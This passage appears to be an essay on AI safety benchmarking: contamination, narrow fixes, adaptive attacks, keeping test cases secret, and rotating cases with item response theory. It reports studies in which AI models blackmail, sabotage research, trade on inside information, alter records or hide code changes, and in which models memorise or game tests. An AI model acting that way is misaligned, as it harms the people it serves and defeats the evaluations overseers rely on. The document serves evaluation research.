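*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) provides a rough version of the controlled comparison. It had AI models rewrite every prompt in AIR-BENCH 2024, a public set of harmful requests with a very low BenchRisk longevity score. It then ran 14 models on the old and new English prompts and scored both sets of responses with the same automated judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts, and the paper concludes that they are harder.

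Of the 14 models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o can serve as controls because they came out in spring 2024, shortly before the original prompts. GPT-4o is the weaker control because OpenAI kept updating it. Llama 3 8B's score fell by 0.09 and GPT-4o's by 0.02, and the average of the two is about the same as the average drop across all 14 models. Harder prompts therefore seem enough to explain the average drop.

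DeepSeek V3.2's and Kimi K2's scores fell by 0.20 and 0.19, far more than either control's. Kimi K2 had the second-highest score on the old prompts among the 12 models judged on their own behaviour, so it doesn't fit the description in *AIR-BENCH Live* of the largest drops as concentrated among the more compliant models. GPT-4o's and Llama 3.3 70B's scores hardly changed, though both models complied with the old prompts more often than Kimi K2 or DeepSeek V3.2 did.

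Either exposure to the old prompts during training or a particular weakness to the new ones would explain this pattern. Half of the new prompts carry an added device for persuading the model to comply, and scoring these separately from the plain ones would help to distinguish the two explanations. The comparison is uninformative for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model and both scored a perfect 1.00 each time.

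A tester can largely avoid differences in difficulty between old and new test sets by writing both at once. For example, it can write 1,000 cases, publish a random 500 and keep the rest private. The two halves are equally hard on average, though one can still be easier by luck, so the tester doesn't need an older model to estimate the difference in difficulty.

*GIM* (2026), a capability benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public part and a private part. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations on each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.97 and were nearly equal for each model, with a typical difference smaller than the measurement error. Publication therefore does not seem to have inflated the public scores so far. The correlation alone could not show this, because it would stay the same if contamination had raised every model's public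 score by the same amount.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Its results are harder to interpret. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was +8.4 points for OpenAI's models and +3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to keep monitoring, not as evidence of contamination, and that seems right. A model that passes half the tasks could show a gap of 6 points by chance. Every model is also tested on the same two sets, so if the public set happens to be easier, nearly all of them will appear to have benefited from its publication. The differences between developers are harder to explain by an easier public set, but they are based on only a few models.

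### How different the fresh cases should be

Even a well-controlled comparison can fail to show that a fix is narrow if the new cases resemble the old ones too closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow fix that Anthropic researchers produced on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved 22% of the time in a test that placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on good responses to them.

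Training on responses that only avoided the bad action reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, held-out assessment.

They then trained another copy on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. This copy improved as much on the original test, using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and also did better on the broader assessment. The two versions scored similarly on the original test, and only the broader assessment showed which had improved more generally.

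Contamination can't explain these results. Claude Sonnet 4's initial training took place before the dilemmas were published, and the researchers' own training data imitated the test cases without including them. A tester who wrote fresh blackmail dilemmas in the old style would probably have found a low failure rate and no gap between the old and new dilemmas, because the training had covered that style.

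The broader assessment was automated, and Anthropic was testing its own models, so an outside replication would be useful. Still, a developer seems unlikely to invent evidence against its own first fix. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on the lookalike dilemmas, had a near-zero blackmail rate but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

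Fresh cases that closely resemble the old ones are about as hard, so the comparison is fair, but a model with a narrow fix will pass them. Cases that differ more can expose a narrow fix, but testers can be less sure that any added difficulty is the same for an older model. A sensible compromise is to write some fresh cases that are close to the originals and others that differ more. For the furniture newsletter, these might include reworded newsletters, ordinary emails from a colleague and calendar invitations. If the new model fails more often as the cases become less like the originals, and the older model does not, the fix is probably narrow.

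### Can publication make a model fail more often?

An outdated test normally makes a model look safer than it is. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, has reported what may be the opposite effect. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) argue that when a safety test case enters training data, later models may fail more often on its exact wording.

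The study used one test case, an insider-trading scenario that other researchers published in November 2023. In the scenario, an AI system can protect its company's future by trading illegally on inside information, and it passes if it refuses. The Aithos researchers wrote 200 paraphrases: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran every version 100 times on each of eight models.

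According to Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 2 failed more often as the text got longer, and the published wording did not stand out. Four models (Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2) failed most on the published wording and paraphrases of similar length. The most striking results came from two newer models. Qwen 3 almost never failed on the much shorter paraphrases and seldom on the much longer ones, but failed about 31% of the time on the published wording. Llama 3.3 failed about 1% of the time on the much shorter paraphrases and over 85% on the published wording.

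Llama 3.3 nearly always broke the law when tested on the published wording and almost never did when tested on short paraphrases, so either test alone would give a poor description of the model. The study is inconsistent about the longer paraphrases, reporting in one place that Llama 3.3 refused almost all of them and in another that it often failed them.

It is much less clear that publication caused the peak. Claude Haiku 3, the older control model, also failed more around the published wording, although by Aithos Foundation's own account it should not have seen the scenario in training. The foundation suggests that, for older models, the published wording may be especially good at eliciting bad behaviour. That could easily apply to newer models too. Researchers who publish a striking result have usually settled on a version of the scenario that works, so most paraphrases will work less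 well.

Qwen 3 also failed at a similar rate on paraphrases of roughly the original length. If it had memorised the text, its failure rate on the exact wording would probably differ more from its rate on the paraphrases.

An earlier Aithos study offers another explanation for Llama 3.3. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) found that changing only the fictional company's name raised the model's failure rate from 43% to 88%. If a model is that sensitive to wording, its failure rate will peak at many different wordings, and the published text may be one of them by chance.

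Nobody has shown that any of these models were trained on the scenario. Some of the training cut-off dates are community estimates, and the scenario included a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers find and remove test data. The foundation's shorter write-up, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, acknowledges that the cause is an open question and that training a model to avoid the published scenario should have had the opposite effect. To settle the question, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with the scenario in its data and one without.

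The study is good evidence against estimating a failure rate from one wording, but for now it only weakly supports the claim that publication makes models less safe. If that effect is real, comparing old and fresh cases is harder. Publication might lower a model's failure rate on some old cases and raise it on others, so the average could stay the same while the set became less informative.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

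In all these comparisons, the tester fixes the cases before the model responds to them. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence, sees what fails and changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

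A gap like that can exist on the day the tester writes the fixed set, before any decay, because fixed and adaptive tests measure different things. A fixed set estimates the average probability of failure over cases like those in the set, while an adaptive attacker looks for the input most likely to make the model fail. Suppose an assistant ignores 499 of 500 kinds of hidden instruction and always obeys the other one. A fixed set with one case of each kind gives a failure rate of 0.2%, but an attacker who finds the kind the assistant obeys can succeed every time.

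A score from any fixed set, however fresh, is therefore evidence only about attackers who use similar attacks. It will usually be far too optimistic as an estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Adding a thousand similar cases makes the average more precise but doesn't correct this. Finding that the model does equally well on old and fresh cases doesn't correct it either, since both results are averages.

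The results of adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill, time and money, so these tests can't replace fixed ones. If one team breaks a model in a day and another team fails to break a different model in a week, the second model may be safer or the second team may be less skilled. Rerunning a fixed set is the better way to check a model update, but adaptive tests are more useful to a customer deciding whether to let an assistant make payments, because they show how it held up against people trying hard to break it.

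A fresh test set covers only the kinds of failure its writers had in mind, even if the model never fails on it. If a model passes all 500 cases in a set, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.6%, provided the cases are a random sample of the situations in question. That result puts no limit on the failure rate in other situations. After reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic described a broader search of simulated workplaces, which found AI agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. New blackmail cases would not have revealed any of these behaviours.

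## Keeping test cases secret

Fresh test cases stay fresh only until a developer trains on them, so testers often keep them secret. The argument for secrecy has three steps:

1. Developers optimise for the cases they can see.
2. They can't see hidden cases.
3. A score on hidden cases therefore reflects how a model behaves in general.

There is good evidence that public test cases end up in training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers asked a recent model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, to solve one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test. The model solved it and then wrote out the next problems in their original order. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's tasks with their official solutions, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These tests measure ability, not safety, but public safety cases could enter training data in the same way.

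Developers can also optimise for hidden test cases they can guess. If they know the style of a test, they can train on imitations of it, as Anthropic's researchers did with the blackmail dilemmas.

Keeping test cases secret often doesn't hide them from the developer, since a model hosted by the developer receives the text of every case. Even if the cases stay hidden, the results can mislead. The cases can be unrepresentative, a model can recognise that it is being tested, and a developer can submit many versions and release the one that scored best by luck. Secrecy can help prevent developers from training on the cases, but it doesn't fix a bad test, and it makes the test's faults harder for outsiders to find.

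### Economic models of secrecy

Economists and computer scientists have studied when a decision-maker benefits from being unpredictable to people who will adapt to a rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, consider a judge who accepts or rejects applicants based on a single feature. Applicants can spend effort or money to change the feature, but doing so never makes them better qualified.

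Their simplest example carries over to safety certificates. Suppose half of all models are safe and score high, and half are unsafe and score low. The developer of an unsafe model can get a high score by training on the test, which costs half of what a certificate is worth. If the tester certifies every high scorer, every developer of an unsafe model trains on the test, and the tester is right only 50% of the time. Certifying everybody or nobody is no more accurate. But suppose the tester certifies every high scorer and gives each low scorer a 50% chance of a certificate. Training on the test now raises the chance of a certificate from 50% to 100%, which is worth exactly what it costs, so developers have no reason to do it. The tester is right about all the safe models and half the unsafe ones, or 75% overall.

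Braverman and Garg prove a more general result under reasonable assumptions about the cost of gaming (for instance, that lowering one's score is free). They define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on gaming, and show that some randomised rule achieves the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to game. They also prove that such a rule is unstable when it beats every fixed rule on accuracy. Once nobody is gaming, the judge would do better to stop randomising and trust the scores, but then gaming would pay again. The judge therefore has to be able to make a binding promise to keep randomising. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a randomised rule with probabilities of zero and one.

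The model gives only limited support for secret test cases, because applicants know the odds and nothing in it is secret. Truong and colleagues apply it to AI by analogy, arguing that a developer faces a random score if the hidden cases keep changing. The model also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but few regulators would want to certify half of all unsafe AI models at random.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a situation closer to that of a developer with several risks to work on. An employer rewards a worker for two tasks and wants reasonably balanced effort on both. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If the employer publishes a formula that adds up the two results with equal weights, the worker does only the easier task. Under the opaque scheme, the employer tosses a coin to choose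 between two formulas, each favouring a different task.

Suppose a developer has 90 weeks of staff time, and each week produces one unit of progress against prompt injections or 0.8 units against jailbreaks. If both categories count equally and the developer knows it, it spends all 90 weeks on prompt injections. If a coin will decide which category counts, each week on prompt injections still adds more to the expected reward (0.5 units against 0.4), so a developer that cares only about the average does the same. A risk-averse developer moves some time to jailbreaks to avoid being judged on a category it has neglected. When only one category counts, Ederer and colleagues derive a gap in progress of ln(λ) / (rβ), where λ is the ratio of the time needed per unit in the two categories (here 1.25), r measures risk aversion and β is the reward per unit. The table sets rβ so that a moderately risk-averse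 developer has a gap of 9 units.

| Rule | Progress on prompt injections | Progress on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Known equal weights | 90 | 0 |
| Coin toss, moderate risk aversion | 45 | 36 |
| Coin toss, twice the risk aversion | 42.5 | 38 |
| Coin toss, a tenth of the risk aversion | 90 | 0 |
| Known rule: only the worse category counts | 40 | 40 |

Hiding the weights means paying a risk-averse worker more, to compensate for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task takes less effort. For example, a tester who knew that jailbreaks took 25% more effort to fix could weight them 25% more. Transparency is also better if the worker is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. Hiding the weights is better when the employer values balance enough and at least one of these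 conditions also holds: the two tasks take nearly the same effort, the worker is very risk-averse and results are measured precisely, or the measurement errors on the two tasks are small or nearly identical. Unlike Braverman and Garg's coin toss, this one doesn't depend on a binding promise.

The last row of the table is my reason for doubting that testers need hidden weights.

This published rule is easy to understand and balances effort without randomization. Ederer and colleagues consider only schemes that add up weighted results, and acknowledge that a more complex published scheme could in theory do better than a hidden one. These models therefore support making a developer prepare for everything, which a tester can often achieve without hiding the weights. Hiding the cases themselves is closer to setting an unseen exam, where a student who can't predict the questions does best to study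 the whole syllabus.

### When secrecy discourages real improvement

Keeping a test secret can lead a developer to fix fewer weaknesses than announcing it would, if fixing them all costs more than passing is worth. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, each costing $1 million to fix, and the tester will check one of them. If passing is worth $20 million and the developer doesn't know which weakness the tester will check, each fix adds 10 percentage points to its chance of passing, worth $2 million, so it fixes all ten. If it knew, it would fix only one. But if passing is worth $5 million, each fix is worth only $0.5 million when the test is secret, so the developer fixes none, whereas it would still fix one if the test were announced.

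Hiding a rule can also make it less accurate, because people respond to what they believe the rule is, and the rule's author may misjudge those beliefs. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the increase in error the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which it is positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In that setting, secrecy can multiply the worst-case bound on the decision-maker's mistakes.

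In most of these models, adapting to a test is pure gaming. In safety work it often isn't, because a developer that trains its assistant to resist instructions hidden in emails may make it safer. A rule under which nobody changes anything, the ideal outcome for Braverman and Garg, would then be very bad. Secrecy works best when the developer knows which risks matter and has the resources to work on all of them, but doesn't know the particular test cases.

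### Why AI tests leak more easily than exams

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers, so testing it means sending the full text of every case to those servers. If a tester sends 1,000 secret cases in an afternoon, the developer could have exact copies of all of them by evening, along with the model's responses. A student taking an exam, by comparison, sees the questions once, under supervision, and remembers some of them.

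Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so a tester can run the cases on its own computers. Developers of the most capable closed models rarely allow this, because the files are very valuable and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside tester that has received such a model's files to keep a benchmark secret.

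The simplest way to keep test cases secret is by contract. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms that developers offered outside testers as of November 2025. Anthropic used settings that retain no data, and OpenAI offered the same on request, "if technically feasible". Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they neither logged nor kept test inputs and outputs, though Google's testers shared prompts where both sides agreed. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also promise not to store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The code, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MLCommons also relies on agreements with providers for AILuminate.

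A contract gives a developer a reason not to keep the cases, but the tester usually can't check whether the developer has kept them. A developer can also break the contract by accident, for example if an engineer copies a server's logs into a training set without knowing they came from a safety test.

Testers can instead use each case only once. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a system that builds private tests automatically from recent scientific papers, for instance by asking a model to pick the true continuation of a passage from four options. Each test expires after one round, so a leak can't directly affect later scores. The tester can then publish the expired cases for others to check, although the developer can still learn the test's style from them. A realistic safety test case, with a mailbox and a judging rule, is much harder to produce automatically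 than a multiple-choice question about a paper.

The most ambitious remedy is to run the test where neither the developer nor the tester can see the other's secrets. Trask and colleagues use a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer and the tester each check that it matches the fingerprint of the software they expect. Only then does the developer send in the model and the tester send in the test cases, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall results and shuts down. The developer can hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.

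A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five test questions. The newer pilot ran private AILuminate prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary but lightweight model. Trask and colleagues estimate the computing overhead of this kind of enclave at under 5%.

The tester still has to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude, that the chip's secret keys won't leak, and that no software layer has a serious flaw. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and many of the researchers worked there. That doesn't weaken the encryption, but a sceptical tester would probably prefer another company's cloud. An enclave also can't prevent a developer from learning gradually from overall scores, or prove that customers will get the same model the tester tested.

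### Secret cases with a published design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. By content they mean the prompts, the answer keys and the rules for turning answers into a score. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does. They compare several existing tests, including these four:

| Test | Test cases | Design |
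|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US university admissions test | Secret while in use | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias |
| SEAL, language model rankings by the company Scale AI | Secret | Broad categories and general method, but few specifics |
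| HELM, Stanford's language model evaluation | Public, apart from some medical items | Full documentation of 42 scenarios and seven kinds of measurement |

NIST's secrecy is the easiest to trust, partly because NIST has no commercial stake in the results. It also doesn't have to send its test images to companies, because they submit their software to NIST. SEAL has to send its prompts to hosted models, so Scale tries to limit the effect on results by excluding models that may already have seen the prompts. Outsiders can't reproduce SEAL's results, and they have an added reason to want to because Scale also prepares training data for developers. HELM's prompts are public, which lets anyone check its scores but also lets anyone train on the prompts.

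Truong and colleagues seem to like the SAT best as an example to follow. Its most persuasive feature is that the College Board, which runs it, can compare scores with students' later grades. Safety testers would struggle to do the same because they would need a record of how often each AI model caused harm in real use, and serious failures are rare and often go unreported. A published design can explain what a safety test is supposed to measure, but there may be little evidence that the test measures it.

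Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring. They count the scoring rules as content, which they want to keep private, but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be public. For safety tests, the written judging rule should be public, because a failure rate means little to a customer who doesn't know what counts as a failure. A tester worried that developers will exploit an automated judge's quirks could keep the judge private and publish how often it agrees with human reviewers.

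### Publishing everything or nothing

The best argument for full openness is that secret tests can contain mistakes that nobody outside will catch. A judge might count a refusal as a success for the attacker, or a case might have no safe answer. Publication also helps people the tester never thought of, such as a small company that reads the furniture newsletter and protects its own assistant against it. Supporters of openness accept that published cases will become contaminated, and want to keep adding new ones to make up for it.

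The best argument for keeping a test's design secret, along with its cases, is that a published design may reveal too much. A developer that reads the design and a few sample cases can generate thousands of imitations and train on them. A hidden test drawn from the published categories might then not reveal how narrow the resulting safety improvement is. But if the design is secret too, outsiders can't tell a careful test from a careless one.

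Publishing test cases seems clearly better when the goal is to find and fix weaknesses, because scores matter less there. When customers or regulators will act on a score, keeping the cases secret but publishing the test's design is a better default. The tester can address the argument for full secrecy by announcing most of the risk categories and warning developers that the test will also cover some unannounced ones.

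### Contesting a failure on a secret case

Suppose a regulator announces that an assistant leaked a user's calendar in one of 500 secret test cases, but refuses to show the developer that case. The finding could have serious consequences for the developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

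The developer may first doubt that the test ran as the regulator describes. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, recommends tying every private evaluation to fixed versions of the cases, the code, the judge and the settings. A regulator could do the same and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the cases before the test. It could later prove that it hadn't altered the cases, without revealing their contents. If the test took place in an enclave, the signed record would also show which software ran.

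None of this shows that the case was fair. Someone other than the regulator has to read it to establish that. The two sides could agree on independent reviewers who are bound to secrecy. These reviewers would apply the published judging rule to the case and the response. They could also have the case run a hundred times, since a model that leaks the calendar in one of those runs has a different problem from one that leaks it every time.

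To repair the model, the developer needs some detail about how it failed. Outside testers have given Anthropic summaries of their findings so that it could try to reproduce them, and a summary such as "the assistant obeyed instructions hidden in an email" may be enough. If not, the regulator can write 40 new cases that test for the same weakness, give the developer 20 and keep 20. If the assistant fails 8 of the first 20, the developer has eight failures to study. After the repair, the regulator runs the other 20 and the original case. Passing all 20 would be encouraging, but the true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 14%.

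The new cases may not reproduce the failure. The weakness would then seem to be specific to the original wording, and the developer can't find it or argue properly that it doesn't matter. If the regulator still wants to impose a penalty, it should reveal the original case so that the developer can defend itself. Losing one secret case out of 500 is a small sacrifice for that. If the model had failed 50 cases, revealing them all would be a greater loss, but the regulator could base the penalty on a few of them and keep the rest secret.

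The developer may already have received the case when the regulator sent it to the hosted model. If logs exist, the regulator can use the exception in the Code of Practice to let the developer look up that one exchange. Under a strict contract there would be no logs, so the regulator would have to give the developer the case.

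## Replacing test cases without losing comparability

Even a secret test case eventually stops being useful, because a developer learns of it or every new model passes it. Rotation means replacing some cases while the test keeps measuring the same thing. For example, a tester might swap 100 of 500 prompt-injection cases for 100 new ones of the same kind and keep the same judging rule. If the tester adds new cases without removing any, the ones that are no longer useful keep lowering the failure rate. Building a new test is different from rotation because the old and new scores may measure different things. MLCommons built a new test when it replaced its version 0.5 safety benchmark with AILuminate. According to McGregor and colleagues, more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing the faults that the benchmark's makers had found in version 0.5.

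Replacing test cases can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails 60 of 1,200 cases, or 5%. The tester retires 300 cases that the model passes and writes 300 replacements, and the model fails 60 of them. It now fails 120 of 1,200, so its measured failure rate has doubled to 10%. A tester who replaces cases needs a rule for retiring them and a way to put old and new scores on one scale.

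### When to retire a case

The simplest rule is to replace cases on fixed dates. If a tester announces the dates in advance, nobody can easily accuse it of swapping cases to help or hurt a particular model, and customers know when a score will expire. But under a yearly schedule, a case that leaks in January stays in the set until December, when the tester retires it along with cases that are still good.

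A tester can also retire a case once it knows that a developer has seen it, for instance after revealing it in a dispute over a failure. This rule is easy to apply and hard to object to, but testers often don't know which cases the developers of hosted models have kept. A tester who assumed that developers keep every case would have to retire each one after its first use.

The third option is to retire cases that no longer help distinguish between models. MLCommons plans to use this rule for AILuminate, and lists falling discriminative power, ceiling effects and growing correlations between prompts as reasons to replace a case. The rule can detect saturation, which an exposure rule would miss. But some models will already have received inflated scores by the time a case's statistics change. The rule also can't distinguish a narrow patch from a real improvement, since models pass the case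 either way.

I would combine the three, retiring cases immediately after known exposure, reviewing the statistics every round and setting a maximum age for everything else.

### How much information a case provides

Item response theory, which the makers of school and professional exams use, gives a way to measure this loss of information. In its two-parameter model, the chance that an AI model fails a test case is

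P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b))).

Here s is the model's susceptibility, b is the case's threshold and a is its sharpness. The threshold is the susceptibility at which a model fails the case half the time, so even quite resistant models often fail a case with a low threshold. Sharpness determines how quickly the chance of failure rises as susceptibility passes the threshold. Researchers estimate all three from a table of which models failed which cases. They usually write the formula for the chance of a safe response instead, which reverses the signs of s and b but is otherwise equivalent.

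The information that a case provides about a model is a²P(1 − P). The information from separate cases adds up, and the standard error of the model's estimated susceptibility is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a case with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the figures are:

| Model's susceptibility (s) | Chance of failure | Information | Cases needed to match 100 at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
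| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 100 |
| −1 | 18% | 0.34 | about 170 |
| −2 | 4.7% | 0.10 | about 550 |
| −3 | 1.1% | 0.024 | about 2,300 |

As models become safer, moving from s = 0 to s = −3, the case provides about 1/23 as much information, even if it has never leaked. A new case with the same sharpness and a threshold of −3 would bring the information back to 0.56.

Sharp cases also go stale faster. A case with a = 1.5 provides nine times as much information at its threshold as a case with a = 0.5 does at its own. But if both have a threshold of 0, the blunter case provides more information about a model at s = −3 (0.037 against 0.024).

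In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models. Sharpness varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so some cases are far more informative than others. On three of the benchmarks, about ten cases chosen to suit each language model estimated its full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 cases random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A tester with 1,200 cases therefore has less to gain from choosing the most informative ones than a tester who can run only a few.

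Estimates for individual cases are also noisy. The researchers split their models into two halves and picked the 25 cases that seemed sharpest in the first. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those cases kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the second half. After they adjusted the method to restrain extreme estimates, the figure rose to 68%. A tester with results from only a few dozen models should be slow to retire a case because of one bad estimate.

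Testers still need harder cases when a test is saturated, although item response theory is sometimes said to rescue such tests. The theory can spread out the models' scores, but it doesn't add any failures to learn from. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,000 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, on which 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Its estimates for those 67 models ranged widely, from 1.19 to 6.06 on a scale where higher is safer. But a model with a safety score of 0.999 has failed only one prompt in 1,000, so one different response could change its estimate a lot.

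A single susceptibility figure can also hide what a test measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Replacing harmful requests with harmless ones that look dangerous changes what the test measures, even if the new cases are just as informative. Replacements should therefore come from the same category as the cases they replace.

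### Linking versions with anchor cases

An anchor case stays in the test set from one version to the next so that testers can compare scores across versions. They need a link like this because each new statistical fit has its own zero, usually the average of the models in it. If this year's models are safer than last year's, zero has moved, and testers can use the anchors to measure how far.

Suppose 100 anchors had an average threshold of 0.4 in last year's fit and 1.4 in this year's, with the same spread. The cases are the same, so the tester concludes that the scale has moved by 1.0 and subtracts 1.0 from every threshold and susceptibility in the new fit. An average new model, at 0 on the new scale, is at −1.0 on the old one. It has an 18% chance of failing the case in the table, compared with 50% for last year's average model. If the spread of the thresholds had also changed, the tester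 would have to rescale the new figures before shifting them.

Once the thresholds are on one scale, a tester can compare models tested on different sets of cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rely on this for their short tests. The comparison requires each case to have the same threshold for every model, which is no longer true once some developers have trained their models on that case.

Developers are especially likely to learn the anchors, because anchors stay in use longest. Suppose this year's models are no safer than last year's, but their developers have learned the anchors. The models fail the anchors less often, so the average threshold seems to rise from 0.4 to 1.4, and the tester reports the same one-unit improvement as before, even though the models have not become safer. The error also affects scores on the fresh cases, because the tester used the anchors to place the whole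 new version on the old scale.

A tester can reduce the risk by giving developers no feedback on anchors and by limiting how long each one is used. For example, the tester might keep each anchor for three versions and introduce new anchors before retiring the old ones. However, every link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.05, a chain of nine independent links has a standard error of 0.15.

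The tester can also check anchors against each other. If 90 of them shift by 0.2 and the other ten by 1.5, those ten have probably leaked and the tester should drop them. This check won't work if all the anchors leaked together. A statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call person-fit might still help, because it flags a model whose passes and failures form an unlikely pattern for its overall level. They told models to behave with maximum caution on only part of a test, and the statistic flagged 80–100% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They did not try it on leaked cases, but a model that passes difficult anchors and fails easy fresh cases should produce a similarly unlikely pattern.

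Perhaps the best protection is to anchor on models as well as cases. A tester can keep the files of several open-weight models and run them on every version of the test, since a stored model doesn't change. If these models score lower on a new version, the tester can correct for its added difficulty, as with the older model used earlier to compare old and fresh cases. The stored models will eventually fail nearly everything and need replacing, but until then they provide a second way to compare versions. If new models appear to improve much more when versions are compared using the anchor cases than when they are compared using the stored models, the anchor cases have probably leaked.

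### The replacement budget

The number of new cases a tester needs each year is the number of rounds it runs that year, times the number of cases in the set, times the share it retires each round. A tester that runs six rounds a year with a set of 1,200 cases and retires 25% each round needs 6 × 1,200 × 25% = 1,800 new cases. If reviewers reject half of all drafts, writers have to produce 3,600 drafts.

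Little information about prices is public. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability Prompt EOI*, a 2024 call for suppliers, offered a "smaller budget" for a pilot of about 200 prompts and a "bigger budget" for about 50,000 prompts in each of four languages, but gave no figures. For illustration, if an accepted one-line prompt cost $20, 1,800 of them a year would cost $36,000. If a simulated mailbox with a tested judging rule cost $500, the same number would cost $900,000. A schedule that is affordable for simple prompts could be too expensive for realistic tests of AI agents.

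New cases also need calibration. Running 1,800 of them once on each of 50 models produces 90,000 responses, and a person or a program has to judge each one. If some of the models are hosted, their developers receive the cases before the cases have counted towards any score. A tester can avoid this by calibrating only on open-weight models run on its own computers. But if those models are much more susceptible than the hosted ones, the thresholds will be least accurate for the safest models, which are often the ones customers most want to compare.

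### AILuminate

MLCommons designed AILuminate expecting to replace its test cases. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), tests general chatbots in English on 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. Each test case is a single prompt representing a user who either asks for harmful material directly or knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None of the prompts represent an expert attacker who adapts to refusals, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that such an attacker would get substantially more unsafe responses.

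MLCommons randomly divided the benchmark's 24,000 prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. A tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, while the official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

Because the split is random, comparing a model's scores on the two sets is a simple check for narrow patching if the same judge scores both. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists an online practice test, which uses the same private AILuminate judge as the official test, and an offline one, which uses open-source judges.

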